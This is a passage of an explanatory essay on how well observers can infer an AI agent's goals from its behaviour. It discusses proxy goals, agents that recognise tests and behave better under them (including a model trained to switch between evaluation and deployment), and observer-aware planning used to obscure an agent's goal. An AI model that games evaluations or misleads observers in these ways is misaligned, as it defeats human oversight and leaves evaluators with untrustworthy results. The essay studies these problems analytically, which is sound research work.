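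Now the AI has to treat people who also take a second drug, which puts all their blood pressures at level A. Nobody has seen patients of types 2, 3 and 5 at that level. According to one world model that fits all the data, treatment 1 would now work for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. According to another that fits equally well, the figures would be 40 per cent for treatment 1 and 80 per cent for treatment 0. The AI would prescribe treatment 1 if it had learned the first model and treatment 0 if it had learned the second.

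The limits follow from simple counting. The second drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent of patients already at level A. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half, which contributes 0.4 and 0.2 to the two success rates. The other 60 per cent could respond in any way. If treatment 1 fails for all of them and treatment 0 works for all of them, treatment 1 trails by 0.4:

0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

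In the opposite case it leads by 0.8. Since the AI may expect anything between these extremes, the observer can't rule out either treatment. With the same success rates at level A, she could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two thirds of patients had been at level A from the start.

The newcomers may not respond like the patients who were already at level A, because whatever gave those patients their blood pressure may also affect how they respond to treatment. If the observer knew that it didn't, she could expect both groups to respond alike and predict the choice, since treatment 1 would then be clearly better. Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of this kind narrows the limits, and so can data from several environments.

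The limits widen when the observer has to give up an assumption. Each figure in the table is the smallest lead one treatment could have over the other in the AI's estimation. The observer can rule out a treatment only when the other treatment's smallest lead is above zero.

| What the observer knows | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's goal, and that its model fits the old environment exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
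| The same, but the model's probabilities may be off by 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy that agrees with at least 90% of true successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the AI has formed its own proxy for health. When a patient is well, the proxy agrees at least 90 per cent of the time, but when a patient is ill, nothing limits what it may count as success. Treatment 1 is therefore guaranteed only to score at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 by the AI's standard, while treatment 0 could score as high as 1. If the observer knew nothing about how the proxy relates to health, both figures would be −1. For the case in the last row, Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of data from the old environment would rule out any decision.

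The parcel's observer can do the same calculation. Suppose the town is about to cobble every street. On streets that are already cobbled, a fast delivery has averaged 0.9 and a careful one 0.784. On the other streets, once they are cobbled, a fast delivery might be worth nothing and a careful one at most 0.8. She can be certain that the robot will go fast only if at least 87 per cent of past trips were over cobbles.

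These limits allow for every world model that fits the data, including strange ones. A person who knows something about blood pressure or cobbles would dismiss many of them, often rightly, much as someone using a simplicity prior would dismiss a goal that lists 25 moves. But her confidence would come from what she knows about medicine or streets, because the agent's behaviour fits the strange models too.

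### Behaviour that changes when someone is checking

A test is also an environment, and an agent may be able to tell it from ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what an evaluator can infer about such an agent from its behaviour in tests. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the agent's behaviour only in a finite set of situations.
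2. Agents' policies may depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested, such as the wording of a prompt.
3. There are two hypotheses about the agent that imply the same behaviour in every situation the test covers and different behaviour elsewhere.

Each possible result of the test is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the test can't distinguish between them, however many times it is repeated.

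The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. It is harder to establish how often a realistic agent has a plausible double of this kind. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, not a universal impossibility. It also covers only evidence from behaviour, so an evaluator who could inspect the agent's internal workings might still be able to tell the hypotheses apart.

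In a simulated example of such a double, two agents cross a grid with deadly lava. Every test layout has guard rails beside the bridge, but in deployment the rails are there only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky short cut whenever it sees few rails.

| | Failures in the test | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
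| Avoids lava when it sees rails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

A hundred thousand test runs didn't distinguish the agents. But the second agent must have failed in nearly every layout without rails, so a tester who had removed the rails a few times would have seen it fail. Varying the test rules out doubles that rely on an obvious cue, though not every double.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer with one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. The model made no errors on new prompts. When the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and neither label in two thirds of cases. This shows that deliberate training can produce a model that switches in this way, but not that ordinary training does. A tester who reworded the instructions would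 also have noticed that something was wrong.

An agent can behave differently in tests only to the extent that it can recognise them. Let *Z* be whatever the agent can perceive and *R* the situation it is in, either a test or deployment, with equal chances. If *I* is the mutual information between them in natural units, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, then:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × *I*(*Z*; *R*))

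The difference here is the total variation distance, the most that the probability of any set of actions differs between the two situations. It is zero if the agent can't tell from its percepts whether it is being tested. A robot could fool an engineer who opens boxes only on Mondays by replacing knocked parcels on Mondays and delivering everything fast for the rest of the week. He would record an average of 0.882, while the observer would get 0.74 on other days. If the engineer instead draws lots for which boxes to open after the robot has left, the robot can't tell which ones he will check.

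Real tests of language models do give clues. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that a model's recognition of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. How much this matters depends on what the model does with the recognition. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and as usual otherwise, and that the tests it recognises are typical. If it recognises a share *r* of tests and fails in 1 per cent of all of them, its usual failure rate is 1/(1 − *r*) per cent:

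| Share of tests recognised | Usual failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02% |
| 20.6% | 1.26% |
| 90% | 10% |

On these assumptions, recognising a fifth of the tests has little effect on the estimate. The rise in the recognition rate is more worrying than its current level, because the error grows quickly once a model recognises most of its tests. The assumption that recognised tests are typical is also doubtful. If a model recognises mainly the tests that tempt it to misbehave, as might happen when the temptation looks contrived, the observer could miss most of its failures even at a low recognition rate. The measured rate may also be too low, because a model may recognise a test without giving any sign of it.

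### How well people read a learning robot

So far the observer has been an ideal reasoner. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied what real people infer when they watch a robot learn. In the main experiment, 34 people watched clips of two simulated robots. One cleaned a room while avoiding vases, and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. Each person saw three clips of each robot, one each from early, middle and late in its training, and after each clip estimated, as a percentage, how far the robot had learned its task.

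The estimates rose steadily for both robots. People thought the cleaning robot was learning faster at first and the other overtook it later. The rewards the robots had collected showed the same pattern, so on average people could tell from behaviour alone how the learning was going. Early on, many people said a robot lacked knowledge, but by the last clips hardly anyone did.

Participants were less reliable at identifying the robots' goals. In an earlier experiment with nine people, one participant inferred that the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although nothing in its reward concerned safety. In the main experiment, some said that the second robot was trying to place the medicine safely for the patient, but its reward depended on how close the box was to the target, with a large bonus for getting it there.

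To judge progress, people only had to assess what they had just seen. To predict what a robot will do in a new room, they need to know its goal, and a goal they have projected onto it can mislead them. An observer who sees her parcel robot slow down for puddles may conclude that it is protecting her vase. If it slows down only because slipping would delay it, she will wrongly expect it to slow down on dry cobbles, which could jolt the vase but aren't slippery.

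The evidence is limited because the main experiment used only two robots, and participants had read a description of each robot's task and rewards beforehand, which an ordinary customer wouldn't have done. Participants also rated learning they had just watched, so the match between their ratings and actual progress doesn't show that they could have predicted the next clip.

### Building an agent that is easier to predict

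Engineers can also design the agent so that an observer can interpret its behaviour. In observer-aware planning, the agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what the observer believes. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends this to observers who see only part of what the agent does.

Their agent knows the full state of the world and everything the observer sees. It assumes that she takes it for a nearly optimal planner with an ordinary goal and that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. It can therefore compute what she believes at each step, and its reward depends on those beliefs. The reward can favour any of these properties:

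- Legibility: the observer's beliefs are close to the agent's actual goal.
- Explicability: she gives little probability to the idea that the agent is moving at random.
- Predictability: her best guess about the agent's next action, or its next position, is usually right.

In one test, the agent crosses a maze towards one of three possible goals, and the observer sees only one row of cells. When its goal is on the left, the legible agent goes to the leftmost visible cell and returns to it several times before moving on, so that the observer becomes confident about where it is going. This makes the trip longer. The average travel penalty rises from 0.13 to 0.15 for the left goal and from 0.11 to 0.18 for the middle one. In a different maze, planning for predictability cut the combined penalty for wrong guesses and travel from 3.41 to 1.61.

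An agent rewarded only for being predictable can fail to reach its goal. In one maze, the agent found a place where the observer kept correctly guessing that it would move down, although she was mistaken about where it was. It stayed there and never reached its goal. Lepers and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty for every move. Similarly, if an engineer rewarded a parcel robot only for correct guesses, it could stay in the depot because that would make it very easy to predict.

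This kind of planning is also computationally hard. Deciding whether an agent can reach a given score within a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving PSPACE-complete problems. The mazes in these experiments were small, and some calculations had a one-hour time limit.

A more basic limit is that the experiments involved no people and relied on an assumed model of the observer. The agent's calculations are only as good as its model of what she sees and how she reasons. Hilpert's participants didn't reason like that model, since they read concern for safety into a reward that had none. In the model, she also believes that the agent ignores her. Suppose she thinks the parcel robot is equally likely to be fetching a replacement or running another errand. She expects it to pass her window on 60 per cent of trips for a replacement and 20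 per cent of other trips. When she sees it pass, her probability that it is fetching a replacement rises to 0.75. But if the robot has started to pass her window on every trip for a replacement and on no other trip, the correct probability is 1. She would get the full benefit only if she knew about the new rule, and the engineer could simply tell her about it.

The robot could also use the same calculations to mislead her. Research on observer-aware planning includes obfuscation, in which an agent chooses its actions to hide its goal. If the robot can work out which route would convince her that it is fetching a replacement, it can take that route even when it isn't fetching one. The accuracy of her forecasts then depends on why the robot takes the route, which she can't learn by watching it pass the window.
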